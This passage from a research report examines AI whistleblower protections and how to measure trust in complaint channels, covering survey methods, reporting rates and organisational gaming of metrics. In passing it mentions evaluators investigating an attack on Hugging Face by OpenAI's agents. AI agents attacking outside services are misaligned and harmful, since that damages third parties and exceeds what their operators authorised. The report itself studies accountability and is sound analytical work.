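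Bullock and Arnold argue that the words "substantial and specific" probably exclude highly speculative harms, in response to the concern that a broader standard could encourage employees to report every speculative fear. The federal bill may therefore not protect someone who warns about an unfamiliar danger before there is much evidence for it.

### The 2026 best-practice guide

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) sets out what a strong law should contain. Koch founded AIWI, so this is a campaigner's standard, though it draws on guidance from a US government whistleblower office and Transparency International, an anti-corruption group.

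| | Ganz and Koch's guide | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 87 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Dangers to public safety, health or national security; any breach of state or federal law | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses; lawbreaking |
| Who has protection | All staff, former staff, applicants, contractors and outside evaluators | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Staff, former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Current and former employees; the 2026 version adds contractors |
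| Updates for the whistleblower | Monthly from the company; deadlines for authorities | Monthly from large developers | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months | No duty on companies |
| Going to the press | Not recommended for US law | Not protected | Protected in limited circumstances | Not protected |

Several of the guide's recommendations address features of AI work that older laws overlook. Safety researchers are employed to find dangers, so an employer might argue that a researcher's warning was part of her job rather than whistleblowing. The guide recommends protecting such warnings. It also recommends letting foreign employees stay in the country while they contest a dismissal, since losing a job can mean losing a visa.

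Another problem is that compensation for dismissal may not cover equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median engineers' pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Compensation that covered only salary could leave a dismissed engineer short by around $250,000 or more for each year out of work. The guide recommends that the law explicitly include equity in compensation.

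It would also presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. This matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Under the presumption, a company in OpenAI's position would have to prove its account if the objection counted as a protected report.

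Employers can fairly object that someone who expects to be dismissed could file a weak complaint to gain 90 days of protection. Stubben and Welch mention the same risk for internal hotlines. A company could rebut the presumption with good records of the employee's earlier performance, but a small company with poor records might struggle to do so.

The guide also recommends that authorities employ AI experts and publish how many cases they receive, how long these take and how they end. Stronger protection for whistleblowers would achieve little if nobody at the agency could understand their technical reports.

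### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what employees disclose. A dishonest employee could steal valuable research and call it whistleblowing. Leaked details of an unfixed security weakness could help criminals. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, as it notes in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025).

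Companies also prefer employees to report internally first. OpenAI argues that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context that colleagues have and a regulator may lack. A manager can also delay a launch the same day, while an agency might take months to open a case. The hotline study is consistent with this view, since early internal reports may prevent later fines.

These are good reasons to offer an internal channel, but they don't justify requiring people to use it first. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of whistleblowers who won awards, and 95% of those in documented retaliation cases, had first reported internally. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among people who started internally. They describe different groups, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes sense that internal reporters would face more retaliation, because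 an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

US law can also disadvantage employees who report to their company first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they report a securities violation only to their company and not to the SEC. The Department of Justice's reward scheme pays only for information the government doesn't already have, which gives employees a reason to report before their company does.

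When employees report to a government agency in confidence, much of the trade-secret objection no longer applies, because the information does not go to competitors or the public. It is harder to decide what employees may tell private safety organisations, which often have more technical expertise than the authorities.

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article Koch wrote with two others, gives the researchers' side at more length. They say they did not knowingly deal with outsiders more than their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's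 agents, and Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups.

Exactly what they shared is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* and thinks the law would not protect disclosures to private groups and probably shouldn't. Even Ganz and Koch's guide would not clearly change this. It would protect outside evaluators who blow the whistle, but it does not list them among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

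The safety researchers OpenAI fired say their dismissals will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats have asked the company to protect whistleblowers. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, colleagues who are unsure what they may disclose might withhold information they are allowed to share. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling staff in writing which outside evaluators they may talk to and what information they may give them.

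## Measuring whether a channel is trusted

If OpenAI's hotline receives fewer reports next year, outsiders won't know whether staff have fewer concerns or have stopped trusting it after the October dismissals. Any count of complaints has this problem. To find out whether people trust a channel, an organisation needs to measure what they say about it, what they do when something goes wrong and what they get when they complain.

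### What people say, do and get

Surveys can measure how much people say they trust a channel. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) used short statements that would suit most channels, such as that a process "can be trusted" and that Facebook should keep using it. But people can trust a channel in one respect and not in another, so the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asks service members several questions about how the military would treat them after a sexual assault. In its *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 41% of women trusted the military to protect their privacy, 45% to keep them safe and 46% to treat them with dignity. The figures for men were 64%, 69% and 69%.

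A survey also has to reach people who have never used the channel. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users in which 230 people had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed didn't know how, and others expected no response. A survey sent only to people who had appealed would have missed both groups.

Four kinds of behaviour are worth recording:

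- the reporting rate, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed;
- drop-out, the share of complainants who stop before a decision;
- return use, the share who complain again if they are harmed again;
- bypass, the share who go straight to a regulator, court or journalist.

None of these is a direct measure of trust. A benefits claimant may appeal to an agency she distrusts because she needs the money, and an employee may go straight to a regulator because it pays rewards. Surveys help explain such choices.

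A complainant's outcome includes the remedy, the time it took and any retaliation. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) usefully separates dispute outcomes for the affected person, such as reinstated benefits or compensation, from system repairs and policy changes. A company that counted all of these as "resolved" could report a high success rate without helping any complainant.

Pending cases need their own category, because an average of only finished cases leaves out people who are still waiting. These results show whether a channel deserves trust, but people who have never used it may not know about them.

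### Why report counts mislead

Suppose two services have 100,000 users each. Service B receives more than twice as many reports of harm as service A, so it looks more dangerous. Then a survey estimates how many users each service harmed.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 200 | 500 |
| People harmed, estimated from a survey | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 50% |
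| Harmed people who did not report | 1,800 | 500 |

Service A harms twice as many people and hears from a much smaller share of them. More reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch found that greater use of company hotlines was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff.

The calculation assumes that each report comes from a different harmed person. If only 100 people sent A's 200 reports, its reporting rate is 5%. The survey and the reports must also cover the same period and the same kinds of harm.

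The survey adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose researchers question 1,000 of A's users at random and find that 20 of them (2%) were harmed. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.0087

or about 0.87 percentage points. The true share is therefore likely to be between 1.13% and 2.87%, which is 1,130 to 2,870 people. Dividing 200 reports by each of these numbers gives a reporting rate between about 7% and 18%. Questioning 4,000 users and finding 80 harmed would narrow the range to about 8% to 13%.

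If the researchers find 10 harmed people among 1,000 of B's users, the same method gives a range from 31% to 130%. A rate above 100% is impossible if nobody reports twice, so 10 harmed people are too few for this formula. But the bottom of B's range is well above the top of A's, so the survey is good evidence that B has the higher reporting rate.

Researchers can also ask each harmed person whether she reported. This guarantees that the reports and the harms match, but the estimate for A would depend on only 20 people. The Department of War's *FY25 Annex 1* uses this method for the military reserves. It estimates that 24% of the women who experienced unwanted sexual contact reported it, but gives no figure for men because the margin of error was too large.

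The questions should describe events, not ask people to diagnose them. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) lists questions from earlier surveys, including one about "someone using my photos in an inappropriate way". A person can answer this without knowing whether AI was involved. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) defines threats and the publishing of someone's private information before asking whether they have happened.

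Even a good survey of a service's users misses deepfake victims who don't use it. Only a survey of the general population could find them. Counting applicants who don't know that hiring software wrongly rejected them requires an audit of the software's decisions.

### Reporting rates in the US military

The US military has calculated reporting rates for sexual assault for years, using a confidential survey to estimate how many service members were assaulted. These figures come from the Department of War's *Appendix B*.

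| Year | People harmed in the past year (estimate) | Reports by service members | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

Reports hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, although the estimated number of victims fell by about a fifth. By 2025 reports had fallen by 6%, but the reporting rate had risen to a third. Baldor (2025), in *Reports of sexual assault in the military fell last year*, describes an earlier fall in reports as reversing a "troubling trend". A fall in reports is good news only if assaults have fallen at least as fast. The department aims for fewer assaults and a higher reporting rate.

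The reporting rates may be somewhat too high. Service members can report an assault at any time, so each year's reports include some older incidents, while the survey covers only the past year. The department also changed its survey questions in 2021, so earlier rates are not comparable.

Critics dispute the number of victims. A study from Brown University's Costs of War project used independent data to estimate 73,695 sexual assaults in the military in 2023, according to AframNews. By that estimate, the reporting rate would be about 10% instead of 25%.

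*New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026), by the campaign group Protect Our Defenders, warns that the latest figures may reflect fear of reporting rather than fewer assaults. Fear would normally lower the reporting rate. But if it also stops people from disclosing an assault in the survey, the estimated number of victims falls and the reporting rate can rise. An AI company that surveys its own users or employees runs the same risk, so an outside body should collect the answers.

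Trust rose along with the reporting rate, but by less. Between 2023 and 2025 the share of women who trusted the military to protect their privacy went from 38% to 41%, and the share who trusted it to keep them safe went from 43% to 45%. Two surveys can't show whether greater trust led more people to report. In both years, the three most common reasons for not reporting were that nothing would be done, that the incident was not serious enough, and that colleagues might retaliate.

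### A campus that repeated its survey

Northern State University in South Dakota surveyed its students about sexual misconduct in 2022 and 2025, and published both years' results in *2025 ARC3 Survey Findings and Recommendations* (2025). It asked all students how they expected the university to respond to a report, and asked those who had experienced misconduct what the university had done. Some of the questions about what the university had done were much like those in the Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire (IBQ).

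| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **All students expected the university to:** | | |
| Take a report seriously | 67% | 77% |
| Punish the person who reported | 11% | 9% |
| **Harmed students said the university:** | | |
| Actively supported them | 44% | 70% |
| Apologised | 14% | 52% |
| Made it difficult to report | 22% | 11% |
| Responded inadequately | 12% | 26% |
| Punished them for reporting | 3% | 19% |

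Students in general became more trusting, and harmed students reported much more support. But far more harmed students also said the university had responded badly or punished them. A survey covering only general trust or only supportive acts would have missed this increase.

The change may be smaller than it looks. About 140 of the 1,083 students invited in 2025 responded (13%), a lower rate than in 2022. If 40 of them had experienced misconduct, 19% would be about eight people, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. Most harmed students had told nobody before the survey, so it is unclear what many of them meant when they answered questions about the university's response to a report.

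The university seems to have misread one of its results. Its chart shows that the share of harmed students who said the university believed their report rose from 38% to 68%. In the text, the university wrote that the share stayed at 38%, and it recommended staff training partly for that reason.

Some of the survey's questions cover everything since the student enrolled, so an incident from 2022 could appear in both rounds. Utah State University's 2025 survey used a better method, focusing on experiences since May 2023, shortly after its previous round (*USU Releases 2025 Campus Climate Survey Results on Sexual Misconduct*). An AI company could likewise ask only about the past year and repeat the same questions each time.

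### Which features predict trust

No published study appears to have examined which features predict trust across different kinds of AI redress channel. Wang and colleagues come closest with their experiment on AI hiring, but they studied one setting and measured which system job seekers would choose, not whether they trusted it. The other evidence comes from content moderation, ombudsmen, the military and older psychology experiments.

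In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 US adults to report an offensive post using one of 54 versions of a report form, assigned at random. Showing the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent. A text box made people feel more able to express their objections. Offering a detailed list of violations, rather than a simple list or none, made no clear difference to how transparent the process seemed. In their written answers, participants also asked for updates and a way to track their reports. The posts and forms were simulated, and nobody received a decision.

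*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* found that participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

In the table below, "shown" means a study linked the feature to trust or something close to it, such as perceived fairness or willingness to accept a decision. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect or mixed, and "untested" means no study found for this report measured the effect.

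| Feature | Indicator | How to collect it | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of the decider | Share of complaints decided by someone the organisation cannot dismiss | Contracts and staff records | People preferred expert panels to algorithms, but the experiment did not isolate independence | Plausible |
| Acknowledgement and tracking | Share of complainants who get a case number within a day and can check progress | Case records; test complaints | Participants asked for it, but Shim and Jhaver did not test it | Untested |
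| Time to decision | Median days since the first report, including open cases | Case records | Rejected borrowers cared more about the speed of a review than about who did it | Plausible |
| Complainant control | Share who could describe the harm in their own words and choose what happened next | Survey of complainants | A text box increased people's sense of having a say; in older experiments, having a say made procedures seem fairer | Shown for perceived fairness |
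| Reasons given | Share of refusals with a specific reason | Independent check of a sample | Job seekers preferred systems with explanations, but sending users to general guidelines reduced trust | Plausible |
| Remedy rate | Share of valid complaints that lead to a remedy | Case records; independent check of a sample | Ombudsman users who won were much more willing to accept the outcome | Shown for a person's own case |
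| Protection from retaliation | Share of complainants penalised within a year | Follow-up survey by an outside body | Fear of backlash is one of service members' main reasons for not reporting | Plausible |
| Published outcomes | Whether the public can see results for each stage | Check of published reports | No study of the effect on trust | Untested |

Even the two "shown" grades are limited. Winning a case makes a person more willing to accept its outcome, but this doesn't mean that a high published remedy rate would persuade strangers to trust the channel.

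*F8.5 Establish capability to successfully remedy user exclusion and harm*, an official guide to complaint systems for digital services, calls transparent tracking "essential for building trust" but cites no evidence. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, but tracking is still worth having for other reasons, such as proving when someone complained.

### Testing a predictor

The cheapest test is to survey people who have used different channels and fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A simple version is

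trust = a + b₁F + b₂W + b₃S

where F is 1 if the channel has a feature such as tracking and 0 if it does not, W is 1 if the person won and 0 if she lost, and S is the severity of the harm. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much more people trust a channel with tracking when their results and the severity of their harms are the same.

Leaving out W, whether the complainant won, could produce a false result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of winners and 30% of losers trust whichever channel they used, and that tracking has no effect. If 80% of complainants win at the channel with tracking and 40% win at the one without it, then 70% of complainants trust the first and 50% trust the second. Tracking would appear to raise trust by 20 points. But if tracking helps people win, for example by reminding them to send evidence, then including W hides part of its benefit. Researchers should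 report the results with and without W.

Slow decisions could also look more damaging to trust than they are, because serious cases often take longer and badly harmed people may be less trusting whatever the channel does. Selection bias is harder to correct. If a channel's reputation is so bad that only optimists use it, they may trust it more than users of a better channel trust theirs. The survey therefore has to include harmed people who did not use the channel.

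The number of channels surveyed matters as well as the number of people. Everyone who uses a channel experiences the same basic design, so a survey of 10,000 people at ten channels covers only ten designs, which is too few to separate the effects of eight design features.

Randomised scenarios, like those in the hiring experiment, avoid much of this because the researcher decides which features each person sees. Wang and colleagues also decided in advance that a feature's value showed no meaningful change if it stayed within five percentage points as error rates rose, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Appeals met this standard, but human involvement did not. Without such a standard, researchers could mistake a study too small to detect an effect for evidence that there was none.

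People may exaggerate small differences when they compare designs side by side. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) found that explanation style affected people's sense of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles. Someone harmed by AI usually sees only one channel, so an experiment should also test people who see a single design. It should tell some of them that they have lost their case.

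A company can run a more realistic test by introducing a feature in stages. For example, a company with four regional complaints teams could add tracking in one region every three months, in random order, and compare regions that have it with regions still waiting. Comparing them in the same month helps the company avoid mistaking the effect of a scandal or a new product for the effect of tracking. With only four regions, the company might need to repeat the test with other teams. It should survey harmed users whether or not they complained, since tracking might change who comes forward.

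Test complaints, like those in the 2024 takedown audit of X, measure how a channel behaves. Researchers can send complaints whose correct answers they know and record whether they get an acknowledgement, how long a decision takes and whether it is right. They should send only as many as they need, because staff who handle an invented complaint have less time for real ones. Test complaints can't measure trust, and they show little about retaliation because the complainant does not exist.

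### An IBQ for AI providers

A version of the IBQ for AI providers has to suit strangers as well as customers. Respondents could start by saying what happened, whether they relied on the company beforehand, and whether they reported the harm, and then answer only the questions that apply to them.

Complaints from AI users suggest some of the questions to ask. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) quotes a user of the Replika companion chatbot who said a moderator sent them a "wall of legalese" and suggested they had probably tried to get round the chatbot's restrictions. Another person said OpenAI had ignored a formal disability complaint for over a month. A third left the companion service Nomi.AI because its developers "got really confrontational" with people who raised problems, and a fourth could not post a report because of technical faults. These are the users' own accounts,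 and they don't show how common such treatment is.

A first draft might ask whether the company did any of the following.

| When | Possible item | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | Promised a protection that did not work | People who used or relied on the product |
| Before the harm | Made this kind of harm seem normal or unimportant | Everyone harmed |
| After the harm | Made it difficult or impossible to report | Everyone who tried to report |
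| After the harm | Failed to reply within 30 days | Everyone who reported |
| After the harm | Suggested that you had caused the problem or were lying | Everyone who contacted the company |
| After the harm | Gave an answer you could not understand | Everyone who got a reply |
| After the harm | Restricted your account, threatened you or penalised you for reporting | Everyone who reported |
| After the harm | Refused to give you records you needed | Everyone who asked for them |

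Each item should offer the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know". Researchers should publish the share of people who answer "yes" to each item as well as any total score, because a threat is worse than a confusing reply. They should also keep the periods before and after the harm separate, as the two-factor version of the IBQ does.

To validate the questionnaire, researchers would first ask a varied group of harmed people, including some who never used the product, to explain each question in their own words. Researchers could then give the same people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, to see whether their answers about past events stay the same. They can also check some answers against evidence. If a person says she heard nothing for 30 days, her emails or the company's records should show no messages to her in that period.

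The hardest test is whether the score predicts anything useful. Researchers could follow complainants for a year and see whether a higher score predicts lower trust, more distress or less willingness to report again, after adjusting for the outcome and the severity of the harm. They should also measure customer satisfaction, because if it predicts them equally well, there is little reason to use a special questionnaire. Reffi and colleagues found no link between the second version of the IBQ and distress, so it isn't safe to assume that a version for AI would do better.

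Such a study would need many participants. In the first IBQ study, about 2% of the women with unwanted sexual experiences said an institution had punished them. If retaliation were equally rare among people harmed by AI systems, a sample of 1,000 harmed people would include only about 20 cases. At a service that harms 2% of its users, researchers would have to survey about 50,000 randomly chosen users to find those 1,000. They could find harmed people faster through victims' groups and complaint records, but those people would not represent everyone harmed.

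### How organisations can game the measures

A target gives staff a reason to improve the figure, even if doing so doesn't help complainants. Suppose a company promises to decide 90% of complaints within 30 days. Staff properly decide 60 out of 100 in time, then close another 35 on day 29 for "insufficient information". The company reports meeting the deadline in 95% of cases. If 25 of those 35 people complain again, each gets a new case number and another 30-day wait.

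To prevent this, the company should measure the time from a person's first report to the final answer she receives, and link repeat complaints to the original. It should also publish its reasons for closing cases. A sudden rise in closures just before the deadline would be a warning sign, and an independent reviewer could check a sample of those cases.

Making people do more work can also improve the figures. *AppealMod* (2023) describes an experiment on r/pics, a Reddit forum, in which 880 banned users appealed over four months. Of these, 442 had to complete an extra process designed to reduce moderators' workload. Only 131 finished it, although those who did typically took less than five minutes. Some of the others may have had weak cases, but some may have decided that nobody would listen.

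Moderators granted 90 of the 880 appeals, about 10%. Suppose they granted 45 in the group with the extra process. That would be 10% of everyone in the group who appealed, but 34% of those who finished the process. A channel that started counting only completed forms could therefore report a higher success rate without granting any more appeals. It should count everyone who starts a complaint, including people who abandon the form.

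A company can inflate its reporting rate by changing how it estimates the number of people harmed. If service A's survey counted only financial harm and found 500 victims, its 200 reports would give a rate of 40% instead of 10%. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) warns that people may also try to game a system by sending misleading reports. An outside body should therefore set the survey questions, keep them the same from year to year, and check a sample of the reports.

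Trust scores depend on whom the company asks and when. The company should survey a random sample of everyone who started a complaint, including those still waiting for a decision, at a fixed time such as 90 days after the first report. Surveying only people who won, or asking just after a friendly first conversation, could inflate the scores.

Test complaints are harder to game only if staff can't recognise them. If every test comes from a new account, staff may learn to handle new accounts with special care. Researchers can reduce this risk by using older accounts and asking real complainants for permission to follow their cases.
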